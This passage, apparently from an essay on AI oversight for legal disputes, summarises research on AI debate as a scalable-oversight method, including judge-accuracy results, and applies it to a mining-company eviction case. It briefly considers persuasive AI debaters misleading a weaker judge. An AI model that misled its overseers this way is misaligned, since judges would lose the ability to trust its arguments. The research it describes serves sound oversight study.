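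Evaders probably have less of an advantage in futarchy than in tax, because a proposer has to publish the policy and wait while traders price it, whereas HMRC may not hear of a tax scheme until years after people have used it. Hanson's limit of one proposal a day or a week would also give reviewers time to run their own searches on each draft. They would still need to judge the results, which current evidence suggests is harder for models than finding them.

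### Debate between AI systems

Two AI systems could argue opposite sides in front of a judge who knows less than they do. In the valley case, one would argue that families would have to leave, and the other that they could stay. Each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge might reach the right answer without doing all the research.

Khan and colleagues tested debate in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using judges who had to answer questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For weaker language models acting as judges, debate raised accuracy from 48% to 76%. Making the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating several arguments and using the most convincing one, also helped judges choose correctly, although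 skilled debaters might have been expected to mislead them more often.

Much of the benefit of debate seems to come from giving the judge access to information. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton and colleagues found that judges did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. When the judge and debaters had the same information, the results were mixed. Judges did consistently better with debate than with a single AI adviser assigned to argue for either the right or the wrong answer. Rahman and colleagues reported a similar advantage over a single adviser in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), in which people judged disputed claims about COVID-19.

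Debate suits part of a court's job quite well. A mining company usually knows much more than a judge about its plans, and a debate could reveal whether the mine needs an empty valley. But the questions in the debate experiments had known answers, and the question of whether cutting off services is "much the same" as eviction may not have one. The company could also afford a better debater than the villagers, so the court would have to give both sides the same model and access to the same documents.
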